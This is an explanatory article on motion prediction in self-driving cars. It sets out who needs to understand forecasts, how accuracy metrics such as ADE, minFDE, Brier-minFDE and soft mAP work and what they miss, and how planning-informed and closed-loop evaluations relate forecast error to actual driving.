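# Whether people can understand what self-driving cars predict, and how to measure it

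## What a self-driving car predicts, and who needs to understand it

A self-driving car's software steers, accelerates and brakes for some or all of a journey. To choose the car's movements, the software has to forecast where each of the other road users will be a few seconds later. Researchers call this forecast motion prediction or trajectory prediction. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 10 m every second, so software that reacted only to current positions would often brake too late.

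Engineers mostly grade forecasts by displacement error, the distance between a road user's predicted position and its actual one. This doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the forecast or tell from it what the car is about to do. The people this matters to range from the engineer who wrote the software to a pedestrian who has never heard of it. What any of them could understand depends first on what the software computes.

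### From sensors to steering

Most developers have built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules for perception, forecasting, planning and control. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces this design to the DARPA Grand Challenges, the races for driverless vehicles that the US military's research agency began in 2004.

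Perception turns camera images, radar echoes and the distance measurements of lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and recent path. Many cars carry several kinds of sensor because each has a different weakness. Lidar works in complete darkness but loses range in heavy rain or snow (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025, *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*). Cameras can read signs and traffic lights but work less well in poor light. Radar measures relative speed directly, at distances of up to 250 m. Many systems also have a high-definition map of lane markings, crossings and stop signs, and the software typically uses only the 50 to 100 m around the car.

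The forecasting module takes the tracks and, where there is one, the map. Wang and colleagues write its task as

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1:t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h:t})$$

Here $o$ stands for what the car has observed over the last $T_h$ seconds, $f$ for the forecasting model, and $\hat{s}$ for the states of other road users over the next $T_f$ seconds. The $p$ means the output is a probability distribution over futures. In the simplest version, a state is a pair of coordinates, $(x, y)$, and a forecast is a list of these pairs, one for each time step. The horizons are short. For example, one split of KITTI, a set of driving recordings, gives the model 2 seconds of past movement and scores it on the next 4.

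Forecasting models differ widely in how easily a person can retrace their calculations. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorts them into physics-based methods, which project current motion forward with explicit equations, pattern-based methods, which learn from recorded tracks, and planning-based methods, which reason about a person's goal and compute routes to it. A forecast that assumes constant speed can be checked with a ruler. According to *TURBO* (2025), the best current models typically use large neural networks, whose forecasts nobody can check this way, although some systems still use methods as simple as linear regression.

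The planner then uses the forecasts to rule out paths that could end in a collision, and chooses the car's path and speed. Control converts that plan into steering, throttle and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) says the modular chain is easier to debug because engineers can inspect, improve or replace one part at a time. However, mistakes in one part carry over to the next. If perception misses a pedestrian, the forecasting model makes no forecast for them, and the planner treats the space as empty. Wang and colleagues complain that the standard tests hide this problem because they usually give the forecasting model cleaner tracks than any real sensor would deliver.

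### Why a forecast holds several candidate paths

Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an intersection in a lane with arrows for both straight on and left. Until the driver signals or starts to edge left, the two movements are equally plausible, and the same past track fits both. A model limited to a single path has to gamble on one of them. Worse, if its training rewards a small average error, it may settle on a compromise between the two, down a line that no driver would take. Most current models therefore produce several candidate paths and attach a probability to each. A candidate path includes timing, so it specifies when the car will reach each point as well as where it will go. (Rudenko and colleagues keep the word "trajectory" for this and use "path" for the positions alone.)

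Traffic law only partly narrows the futures a self-driving car has to consider. Drivers speed, change lanes across solid lines and run red lights, so a forecast that assumed everyone obeyed the law would leave out some of the most dangerous possibilities. Pedestrians are even harder to predict, because they aren't confined to lanes and much of what influences their movements, such as a companion across the street, is invisible to the sensors or hard to interpret.

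Some models instead forecast occupancy. They divide an overhead view of the road into a grid and give the probability that something will fill each cell at each future moment. This suits a planner, which mainly needs predictions of where there will be free space. It suits a human viewer less well, because a basic occupancy grid does not record which road user fills which cell, and a sentence such as "the cyclist will turn left" has to identify the road user. Other models forecast only a manoeuvre, such as a lane change or a left turn, which is easy to put into words but too coarse to steer by.

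Prediction is further complicated because other people react to the car. A pedestrian may cross if it slows and wait if it does not. Wang and colleagues describe methods that propose several plans for the car, forecast how others would respond to each one, and then rank the plans by score. Such a system makes a separate forecast of the pedestrian for each plan, so a display that showed only the forecast for the chosen plan would leave out the comparison that led to the choice.

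### Forecast, plan and anticipation

An invented street scene helps distinguish the terms. A road has one lane in each direction, with the lane centres 3.5 m apart, and traffic keeps to the right. A self-driving car travels along it at 10 m per second. An oncoming car, 60 m ahead, travels at the same speed in the other lane. For the next three seconds the oncoming car drives straight ahead in the middle of its lane, so it is 10 m from its starting point after one second, 20 m after two and 30 m after three. The two cars draw level at the end of the third second.

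An oncoming driver could turn left across the self-driving car's lane into a driveway on that side of the road. The self-driving car must either brake or carry on before it is clear whether the driver will turn.

The *forecast* is the self-driving car's prediction of what the oncoming car will do. It might give a probability of 0.9 to the candidate path that stays in the lane and 0.1 to the one that turns into the driveway. The *plan* is the self-driving car's own course of action, such as holding a speed of 10 m per second or slowing to 5. *Anticipation* is a person's expectation of what the self-driving car will do next. A passenger and the driver of the oncoming car each have one.

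A person can know the forecast and still wrongly predict the car's behaviour. A collision would be far worse than a short delay, so the planner may brake for a candidate path with a probability of only 0.1. A passenger whose screen shows only the more probable path sees a clear road, expects a steady speed, and is thrown forward a little when the car slows. The forecast was reasonable and the plan at least defensible, but the passenger didn't see the less likely path or know roughly how much weight the planner gives it.

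Published work often uses "prediction" for more than one of these. In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) write of systems "predicting" controls and waypoints, which are the car's own plan. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, motion prediction mostly means forecasting how others will move. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), which is the robotaxi company's own engineering material, lists "driving actions" and "agent predictions" as different outputs of the same model. Anticipation happens in a person's head rather than in a model's output, so researchers can only study it by asking people or watching what they do.

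### Systems with no separate forecast

An alternative to the modular chain is end-to-end driving. According to Guan and colleagues, the problem with modular systems is that developers tune each module for its own score. A perception module may excel at detecting objects in ways that matter little to the planner, and a forecasting module may make predictions that the planner cannot use. Developers instead train an end-to-end system as a whole, from sensor data to driving, so that every part is adjusted to improve the final result.

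In its narrowest form, this means a single network that takes in camera images and outputs steering. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, which maps a camera image, some vehicle measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. Such a network may well be sensitive to an oncoming car and may slow down for it, but it contains no list of the car's possible paths that could be displayed or logged. Wang and colleagues consider this a safety problem because, without explicit forecasts, it is hard to judge how the system will handle rare situations.

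Guan and colleagues observe, however, that many influential recent end-to-end designs keep a good deal of internal structure. UniAD, a research system from 2023, still detects and tracks objects, builds a map and forecasts movement, with all of these stages trained to serve the final plan. Engineers can display its forecasts.

Whether the forecast affects the plan depends on how the stages are arranged. In a sequential design, the planner receives the forecast as an input. PARA-Drive, a research system from 2024, runs perception, forecasting and planning side by side from one shared internal picture of the scene, so the planner does not receive the forecast. A viewer could therefore see an accurate forecast on the screen that the planner never used. The PARA-Drive paper also reports studies suggesting that some modules are redundant for planning and that removing them saves computation. If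 forecasting were redundant in a given car, its makers would have a practical reason to leave it out of the version that drives on the road.

Commercial systems are harder to classify because most of what outsiders know comes from the companies. Abdel Madjid and colleagues describe Waymo's software as modular. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), however, Waymo says it trains its model end to end while retaining explicit objects and road features. The system forecasts what other road users will do, generates trajectories for its own car, and checks those trajectories in a separate onboard layer. Tesla presents its system as more purely end to end. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, the company's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, describes one continuously trained network from sensors to controls, along with tools that Tesla has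 built to make it interpretable. His account explains how Tesla trains the network but does not establish whether the network also produces forecasts that an engineer could read.

### The people who need to understand it

How much a person in the car has to understand depends on who is responsible for the driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, the software does part of the driving and a human remains the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the software performs the entire driving task while engaged. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the technically equivalent international text, gives the Level 3 example of a feature that drives in heavy motorway traffic, with a person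 ready to take over if it fails or reaches its limits. Its Level 4 example handles such failures itself but operates only within a mapped-out city centre. Level 5 systems are not confined to a particular area. The same text deprecates the term "self-driving", which is still common elsewhere.

These levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, regardless of what the person actually does. In SAE International's example, someone who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, but is neglecting the job.

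The *engineer* can examine the car's predictions most closely. An engineer can open the logs, replay the street scene, inspect each candidate path and its probability, change the software and rerun the scene in simulation, and may have days to do this. The main limit is the system's design, since a network without intermediate outputs leaves far less to inspect.

A *safety driver* sits in a test vehicle and takes over with the brake pedal and steering wheel when needed. This person sees the road directly and may also have a display. The episode in the street scene lasts three seconds, so any time spent reading a screen leaves less time to brake or steer. The job is disappearing in some places. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla has removed the safety monitors from most of its robotaxi operations outside the San Francisco Bay Area,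 where California's permits still require one.

The *driver supervising a partly automated car* has the same pedals and the same few seconds to react as a test driver, but is usually a customer without a test driver's training. Tesla owners are the obvious example. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), the company does not expect to let customers' cars drive unsupervised before the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its own robotaxi zones. Until then, owners have to notice when the car's plan is bad.

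A *robotaxi passenger* can see the surroundings through the window and whatever the operator chooses to show on a screen. Understanding the car's predictions gives the passenger very little control. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and even in a converted ordinary car, a passenger can usually only call the operator or ask the car to pull over. Passengers may still want an explanation for reasons such as comfort or deciding whether to ride again, but they can seldom use one to prevent a collision in the next three seconds.

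The *pedestrian or other driver* can see the car's position, speed and lights, and whether its nose has dipped under braking, but not its forecast or plan. The forecast is about these people, and they can act by waiting, stepping out, yielding or turning. In the street scene, the oncoming driver's decision to turn left may depend on whether she expects the self-driving car to brake, while the car's plan depends on its forecast of her turn.

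The *crash investigator* works after the event, from whatever the car has recorded. In June 2026 the United Nations body for vehicle regulations adopted what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The rules require an on-board data storage system so that safety-relevant data is available for oversight (UN News, 2026). A proposed amendment to the draft, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have required camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Those images would show an investigator that the oncoming car never left its lane. To learn whether the software had put the chance of a left turn at 0.1 or 0.6, the investigator would need a stored forecast, which a network that maps images straight to steering would not produce.

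## Accuracy: how far a forecast was from what happened

If a car stores its forecasts, engineers can compare them with what the car recorded a few seconds later. They can then turn the displacement errors, which are the distances between forecast and actual positions, into a score in several ways.

### Average and final error

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean gap over all the time steps of a forecast. The final displacement error (FDE) is the gap at the last step only. Wang and colleagues write them as

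$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T\rVert$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the forecast position at step $t$, $s_t$ is the real position, $T$ is the number of steps, and the double bars mean straight-line distance.

In the street scene, let the oncoming car start at (0, 0). The first coordinate runs along its direction of travel and the second points towards the self-driving car's lane, both in metres. Here are two forecasts of its next three seconds:

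| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | (10, 0) | (20, 0) | (30, 0) | | |
| Forecast A | (9, 0) | (18, 0) | (27, 0) | 2 m | 3 m |
| Forecast B | (10, 1) | (20, 2) | (30, 3) | 2 m | 3 m |

Forecast A has the oncoming car travelling at 9 m per second in the middle of its own lane, which is a little too slow. Forecast B has the right forward speed, but the car drifts a metre sideways every second. At the end of B, the oncoming car is at (30, 3) and a self-driving car that has held its speed is at (30, 3.5), so their centres are half a metre apart. B forecasts a head-on crash but has the same accuracy scores as A.

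Wang and colleagues list variants of the formula that square each gap, or that add its lengthwise and sideways parts. A and B still tie under these variants, because both have gaps of 1, 2 and 3 m and each gap lies along a single axis.

### Scoring several candidate paths

A forecast that allows for both a left turn and driving straight on must contain at least one wrong path. If engineers averaged the error over all the candidate paths, a model would lose marks for including a real possibility that didn't happen. They therefore usually score only the candidate path that came closest:

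$$\text{minFDE} = \min_{k \in \{1,\dots,K\}} \lVert \hat{s}^{\,k}_T - s_T\rVert$$

Here $K$ is the number of candidate paths. The corresponding average error is minADE, which sources define slightly differently. Waymo's *Motion Prediction*, the rules for one of the company's public benchmarks, uses the smallest average error among the candidate paths, while Wang and colleagues use the average error of the path whose endpoint is closest to the actual one. The two definitions can give different values for the same forecast.

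Error is much lower when a model can forecast several paths and only the best one is scored. In *CAMNet*, Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia (2025) retrained several forecasting models on Argoverse 2, a large public collection of driving recordings. The best model, Forecast-MAE, had a final error of 4.85 m with one path and 1.68 m with the best of six. Someone who had to act on the forecast at the time would not know which of the six paths would turn out to be the best.

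Now suppose a single forecast contains three candidate paths: A with probability 0.60, B with 0.35, and C, which matches what happened at every step, with 0.05. Both minADE and minFDE are then zero, a perfect score, even though the forecast put 95% of its probability on wrong paths, including 35% on a head-on crash. Both would also be zero if the probability of C were 0.99 or 0.0001, because neither formula includes the probabilities.

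Engineers also report a *miss rate*, the share of road users for whom no candidate path came close enough:

$$\text{MR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\text{minFDE}_i > r\right]$$

The bracket is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, $N$ is the number of road users, and $r$ is the permitted error. Argoverse 2 sets $r$ at 2 m. Models with similar average errors can have very different miss rates. In the tests by Grasselli and colleagues, a rule that assumed constant velocity had a final error of 6.0 m and a small neural network had one of 5.2 m, but the rule missed 94% of the time and the network 46%.

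Waymo's miss rate takes direction into account. According to Waymo's *Interaction Prediction*, a forecast three seconds ahead may be off by up to 2 m lengthwise but only 1 m sideways. The limits widen to 6 m and 3 m at eight seconds, and they shrink by as much as half for slower road users. For the oncoming car, at 10 m per second, the three-second limits are about 1.9 m and 0.95 m. A forecast 1.5 m too far along the lane would pass and one 1.5 m to the side would fail, although Argoverse 2's rule would pass both. A and B, each 3 m off, count as misses under both rules.

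### Scores that use the probabilities

The *Brier-weighted final error*, or Brier-minFDE, adds a penalty for having put too little probability on the path that turned out best:

$$\text{Brier-minFDE} = \text{minFDE} + (1 - p)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of that path. For the forecast with A, B and C, this is $0 + (1 - 0.05)^2 = 0.9025$. The score is no longer perfect, but it isn't easy to say how bad it is, because the formula adds a pure number to a distance in metres. The penalty can never exceed 1. A model that was certain of a single path and ended 0.9 m from the truth would score 0.9, so the formula treats that modest error as equivalent to betting 95% on the wrong futures.

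The penalty affected rankings on the December 2022 leaderboard printed in *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023). The leading entry, BANet, had a best-of-six final error of 1.36 m and a Brier-weighted score of 1.92, so its penalty averaged 0.56. A model would get about the same penalty if it always gave its most accurate path a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if it split the probability equally among six paths. Another entry, GANet, had a slightly smaller final error and fewer misses than BANet but ranked below it because its probabilities were worse.

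Another version, p-minFDE, adds $-\log p$ instead of the squared term. With natural logarithms, the three-path forecast gets a penalty of 3.0, more than three times the Brier penalty. The formula also caps the penalty by setting a minimum probability. In Wang and colleagues' example, any probability below 0.05 counts as 0.05, so a model that gave C a probability of 0.0001 would get the same penalty.

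*Likelihood scores* drop the search for a best path and measure how much probability the whole forecast gave to what happened. The usual form is the negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\log q(s)$$

where $q(s)$ is the probability density that the model assigned to the real path $s$. Lower is better. Ideally, engineers would compare the forecast with the full range of things the driver might have done, but each scene happens only once, so they settle for the likelihood of the one recorded outcome.

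A candidate path is a thin line that no real car follows exactly, so the calculation needs some spread around it. Suppose each forecast position in the street scene is the centre of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every forecast, the three-path forecast scores

$$-\ln\left(0.05 + 0.95\,e^{-7}\right) \approx 2.98$$

The 7 is half the sum of the squared gaps (1 + 4 + 9), which is the same for A and B. Their combined 95% probability adds almost nothing to the likelihood. If C had been given a probability of 0.60, the score would have been 0.51. A different assumed spread would give different numbers, so likelihood scores are comparable only between models scored in the same way.

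### What current benchmarks use

A benchmark consists of a fixed set of recordings, a forecasting task and a scoring rule. Two of the best known rank their entries differently:

| Benchmark | Past movement given | Forecast length | Ranking score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 5 s | 6 s | Brier-minFDE, best of six | minADE, minFDE and miss rate, for one path and for six |
| Waymo Motion Prediction | 1 s | 8 s | Soft mAP | miss rate (used as the secondary score), minADE, minFDE, overlap rate |

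*Towards Consistent and Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Attention* (2024) confirms that Brier-weighted error is Argoverse 2's official ranking score. Waymo's Interaction Prediction benchmark applies soft mAP to joint forecasts for two road users. Waymo is holding no formal competition in 2026, but according to Waymo's *Challenges*, the leaderboards remain open.

Soft mAP is a form of *mean average precision*, which *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) borrowed from research on detecting objects in images. The calculation groups road users by what they actually did, such as going straight, turning left or making a U-turn. Within each group, it ranks the candidate paths by confidence and marks each as a hit or a miss. Going down the ranking, it tracks precision (the share of paths so far that were hits) and recall (the share of road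 users matched so far), then takes the area under the curve of precision against recall. It averages these areas over the groups, so rare U-turns count as much as common straight driving. The "soft" version ignores further hits for a road user that already has one.

The three-path forecast scores badly on this measure. A and B are ranked first and second and miss, and C hits in third place, so precision at that point is only one third. To score well, a model has to rank its best path near the top. Only the order of the confidences matters, so halving all of them would leave the score unchanged. Waymo's rules also do not require the confidences for a road user to add up to 1.

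Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module*, part of an older toolkit for driving recordings, also documents a likelihood score that takes several candidate paths and their confidences. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, a benchmark for simulated traffic, requires 32 different futures per scene and uses likelihoods to score movement, interactions and staying on the road. For a car's own plan, Waymo's *E2E Driving* ranks entries by human raters' scores and uses average distance as the secondary measure.

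### What the scores do well, and what they leave out

The main advantage of displacement errors is that nobody has to draw the correct answers by hand, because the recording shows where everyone went. Wilson and colleagues call such data "self-labelling", and this is how they could offer 250,000 scenes. The scores are also repeatable, and research groups can use them to compare models that work in completely different ways. Waymo keeps the future part of its test recordings secret and accepts only three submissions every 30 days, which makes it hard to tune a model to the answers.

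A forecast's error in metres depends on the test as well as the model, so errors can be compared only when the test is the same. For constant-velocity forecasts on Argoverse 2, Wilson and colleagues report a final error of 17.4 m, while Grasselli and colleagues found 6.0 m. Much of the gap probably comes from which road users each group scored. Wilson and colleagues deliberately chose road users whose movements were unusual or complicated, whereas Grasselli and colleagues note that many of the vehicles in their data were parked or crawling. Neither figure measures how far off the model would be on an ordinary commute.

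According to *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting*, the leading models on Argoverse 2 and Waymo's benchmark are trained to suit each benchmark's own score, and these scores encourage conflicting behaviour. When only the best of six predicted paths counts, a model can spread its paths widely, because the other five don't add to its distance error. A model scored on a single path does better by predicting a compromise between the possible paths.

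The tie between A and B points to a more basic problem, which is that distance doesn't measure consequences. Da, Isele and colleagues make this complaint about ADE and FDE in *Measuring What Matters*, because the two metrics measure accuracy after the event but not the forecaster's effect on the self-driving car. Some benchmarks add other checks, but these are easy to pass. Drivable area compliance counts how many candidate paths end on the road, and B passes because the wrong lane is still road. Waymo's overlap rate counts forecasts in which a road user runs into something. It should flag B if B is the only path, but in the three-path forecast it would check only the most confident path, A, and would not count the crash with a 35% probability.

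A single recording cannot show whether a forecast was reasonable. If an oncoming driver was about to turn left but changed her mind, a model that had given the turn a high probability would score badly even though its forecast was sensible. Such bad luck evens out over thousands of scenes, which makes the average score meaningful, but an investigator looking at one crash has no such average to use.

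### Calibrated probability

A model's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often things happen. Suppose a model gave an oncoming car a 0.1 chance of turning left on 1,000 occasions. If about 100 of the cars turned, the model is calibrated at that level. If 300 turned, it is overconfident that cars will go straight, and a planner that relies on its probabilities will brake too rarely. A single encounter can't show whether the model is calibrated, because a car could turn after a forecast of 0.1 either way.

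A good model has to be calibrated and also distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 10% of oncoming cars on a road turn left. A model that assigned each car a 0.1 probability of turning left would be perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because it would assign the same probability to a car with its indicator flashing as to one speeding straight ahead.

The ordinary Brier score rewards both qualities. It adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for what happened and 0 for what didn't. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that it is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. The Argoverse version keeps only the term for the best path, so it is not strictly proper when there are three or more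 paths.

The street scene shows how. Suppose the oncoming car really would follow A, B or C with chances of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the model has all three paths exactly right, so the distance part is always zero. Stating the true chances gives an average penalty of

$$0.60 \times 0.40^2 + 0.35 \times 0.65^2 + 0.05 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.289$$

Stating 0.63, 0.37 and 0 instead gives about 0.271, so the model gets a better score by assigning the rarest future zero probability. On the full Brier score, the honest forecast is better, at 0.515 compared with 0.519. Ruling out the rarest future matters on the road because it may be the one that calls for braking. A high place on either leaderboard is therefore poor evidence that futures given a 10% probability happen one time in ten. Developers have to check that separately by counting how often those futures happen.

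Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be unreadable. Waymo's benchmark allows six candidate paths for each of up to eight road users, with 16 positions per path, or up to 768 positions in all. Nobody could take in that many during the three seconds of the street scene. Showing only the most probable path can mislead. Five of the six paths for the oncoming car might go straight on at slightly different speeds, with a probability of 0.18 each, and the sixth might turn left with a probability of 0.10. Even a passenger who reads percentages correctly could see a straight line marked "18%" and reasonably conclude that the car was unlikely to go straight, when the forecast gives that a probability of 0.9.

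A designer could merge the five paths and show "straight on 90%, left turn 10%". The merged forecast is much easier to read, and it stays calibrated if the original was. But it omits the differences in speed, which the planner needs to work out when the two cars will meet.

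## Usefulness: scoring a forecast by the driving it leads to

A forecast is *useful* to the extent that the self-driving car drives better because of it. Forecasts A and B have equal displacement errors, but a planner would respond to them differently. It would probably carry on if it received forecast A, in which the oncoming car is only a little slow. It would brake or swerve if it received forecast B, in which the oncoming car drifts into the self-driving car's lane.

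B is a false alarm, so it would usually cause a needless jolt for the passengers. The opposite mistake, forecasting that the oncoming driver will go straight when she is about to turn left, could cause a crash. *Beelines* (Shridhar, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed a separate score for each kind of harm. The safety score is related to recall (the share of real conflicts that were forecast), and the comfort score to precision (the share of forecast conflicts that really happened). In a simulator, the safety score identified unsafe events much more clearly than displacement error did.

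### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

One way to measure a forecast's usefulness is to run the planner twice, once on the forecast and once on what really happened, and compare the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) did this for object detection in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*. They trained a neural network to plan, then measured how much its plan changed when it received a detector's output instead of the true objects.

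Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, object that such a score also measures the planner. A bad result might be caused by the planner, and if the planner needs forecasts in one format, models that produce that format have an advantage. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) describes one such flaw in the planner used for Philion's score, which has no route to follow and so may lack the information to choose between turning left and right at an intersection.

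Ivanovic and Pavone want a score that separates harmless errors from catastrophic ones, works for any planner, takes little computation on large datasets and makes sense to its users. They replace the planner with a *cost function*, a formula that rates how bad a movement of the car would be. Many different planners can minimise the same function.

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) first derives the cost from recordings of human driving in Boston and Singapore. The cost rises if the car leaves the middle of its lane, points away from the lane's direction, is far from its goal, makes strong control inputs, is close to someone now, or is on course to come close to someone in the next three seconds. An algorithm then weights these factors so that the routes people drove have a low cost.

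The next step is to find how sensitive the plan is to each road user. Imagine nudging one person's forecast position slightly and seeing how much the cost changes. The size of that change per metre is the gradient,

$$g_a = \lvert \nabla_{\hat{s}_a} c \rvert$$

where $c$ is the cost and $\hat{s}_a$ is the forecast for road user $a$. For a pedestrian far down a side street, $g_a$ is close to zero.

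Finally, the sensitivity becomes a weight on the ordinary error:

$$\text{piADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a} f_a \cdot \text{ADE}_a \qquad\qquad f_a = 1 + \frac{g_a}{\sum_{a'} g_{a'}}$$

The "pi" stands for "planning-informed". The weighting leaves a road user's error unchanged if that road user has no influence on the plan, and doubles it if they have all the influence. The same weights work with other error measures, such as FDE.

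Ivanovic and Pavone tested the idea on a simulated head-on encounter, with two forecasts that had identical displacement errors. The sensitivity was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the car's path, 0.21 for the one that steered away, and 0.57 for the other vehicle's real movement. Here they used a different weight, which is 1 plus any amount by which the forecast's sensitivity exceeds that of the real movement. The weights are therefore 1.33 and 1, which breaks the tie. (They report the veering forecast's score as 25% higher. By their formula it is 33% higher, and the other is 25% lower.)

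On the real recordings, Ivanovic and Pavone found high sensitivities for pedestrians crossing the road, a jaywalker and a merging vehicle. The road users nearest to the car, such as people on the pavement, were usually irrelevant, so distance would be a poor substitute for sensitivity. The researchers also sorted the errors of one forecasting model, Trajectron++, by sensitivity. The paths it predicted as most likely were most accurate for the vehicles that mattered most to the plan, which an overall average would not have shown.

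However, forecasts played a small part in the learned cost. It gave a weight of 11.9 to being close to someone now and only 0.24 to being on course to come close. Adding the forecast term brought the computed routes only about 4 cm closer to the human ones.

### Forecasts A and B again

If the self-driving car holds its speed, the oncoming car comes within 0.5 m of it under B, measured centre to centre, but stays at least 4.6 m away under A over the three seconds. B should therefore get the larger weight, but it may not, because the gradient measures the slope of the cost function's closeness term. That term is a bell curve centred on the other road user, so it is steep on its sides but flat at the top, where a collision would be.

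Suppose the closeness term has a weight of 1 in the cost, and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1 m. With the weighting from the head-on test, B's error is multiplied by about 1.43 and A's by 1. If the standard deviation is 3 m, B is so near the flat top of the curve that both errors are multiplied by 1, and A and B tie again.

Missed dangers are a bigger problem for this weighting. If the oncoming driver is forecast to go straight but turns left, the forecast's sensitivity is lower than that of her real movement, so the weight stays at 1 and the most dangerous mistake in the street scene gets no extra penalty. Ivanovic and Pavone leave the choice of weights open, so an engineer could count differences in both directions.

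McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) offer one way to do this in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*. One of their weights depends on how much the car's control changes when the true paths replace the forecasts, so it should reflect missed dangers as well as false alarms. Training with their weights improved driving in a suburban simulation. But the calculation needs a planner or controller, a dependence that Ivanovic and Pavone wanted to avoid.

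Weights also cannot change an error of zero, so the three-path forecast that included C would keep its perfect minADE.

### From recordings to driving

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether forecasting models with larger displacement errors lead to worse driving. They ran eight models, ranging from constant velocity to large neural networks, in a closed-loop test, where the car's actions change what happens next. Ivanovic and Pavone had not checked whether models with worse scores drove worse in a moving car.

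Tran and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios with each planner, using SUMMIT, a simulator of crowded streets based on real maps. The simpler planner, RVO, treats the forecast movements as certain and picks a speed that avoids them. The other, DESPOT, allows for uncertainty and for other people's reactions. The driving score averages safety, speed and smoothness. Since the car rarely hit anything with DESPOT, they measured safety by how often it came within 1 m of someone.

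They trained the models on recordings from the same simulator, so unfamiliar streets could not explain a mismatch. Even so, error on the recordings did not correlate significantly with driving performance. With DESPOT, less accurate models even tended to produce better driving.

Tran and colleagues attribute this mainly to the *dynamics gap*. In a recording, the oncoming driver goes straight whatever the forecast was. On the road, a forecast of a left turn might make the self-driving car slow down, which might lead the oncoming driver to turn. Each forecasting model therefore has to forecast somewhat different traffic, because its own forecasts affect what other drivers do. When Tran and colleagues measured errors during the simulated drives instead of on recordings, lower error went with better driving for both planners.

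They also measured how far various changes to the scoring moved the correlation in the right direction:

| Change to the scoring | RVO | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Measure error during the simulated drive | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Score the best of several candidate paths | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Score only road users who may affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Include road users with missing observations | −0.22 | 0.16 |
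| Whole gap to be closed | 1.00 | 1.65 |

Tran and colleagues tested each change separately, so the rows cannot be added together. The third change is the closest to Ivanovic and Pavone's weights, and it closes only 17% of the gap for RVO and 12% for DESPOT. They conclude that developers should address the dynamics gap before refining the weights. With only eight models, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the first and third rows is large for both planners.

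Computing time also heavily affected the results with DESPOT, though not with RVO in these tests, because RVO uses only one forecast per time step. With the simulator running in real time, constant velocity had DESPOT's best driving score of the eight models, 0.753, and took a thousandth of a second per forecast. HiVT, a neural network that takes 24 thousandths, scored 0.616. When Tran and colleagues slowed the simulator to give the planner thirty times as long, HiVT rose to 0.753 and constant velocity only to 0.761. A benchmark with no limit on computing time cannot detect this effect. A faster onboard computer could also change which model is most useful, even if the forecasts stayed the same.

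### Different planners need different forecasts

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, ran the same forecasting models with two other planners. MPCC reads only the most probable path for each road user. RBMPCC reads several and keeps a contingency plan for the less likely ones. The tests used 50 scenes in which the car had to interact with someone, and the driving score runs from 0 to 1:

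| Forecasts | minADE on recordings | Driving score with MPCC | Driving score with RBMPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (the real future) | 0 m | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.23–3.89 m | 0.697 | 0.748 |

With the MPCC planner, simple rules such as constant velocity tied for the best score among the real forecasting methods, but they came last with RBMPCC. MTR-Mini, which has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, did at least as well as the full model with both planners. Small differences in the table may be chance, because a single collision sets a scene's score to zero. MPCC crashed in 12% of scenes even when given the real future, compared with 2% for RBMPCC, so some of the failures were not caused by forecasting errors.

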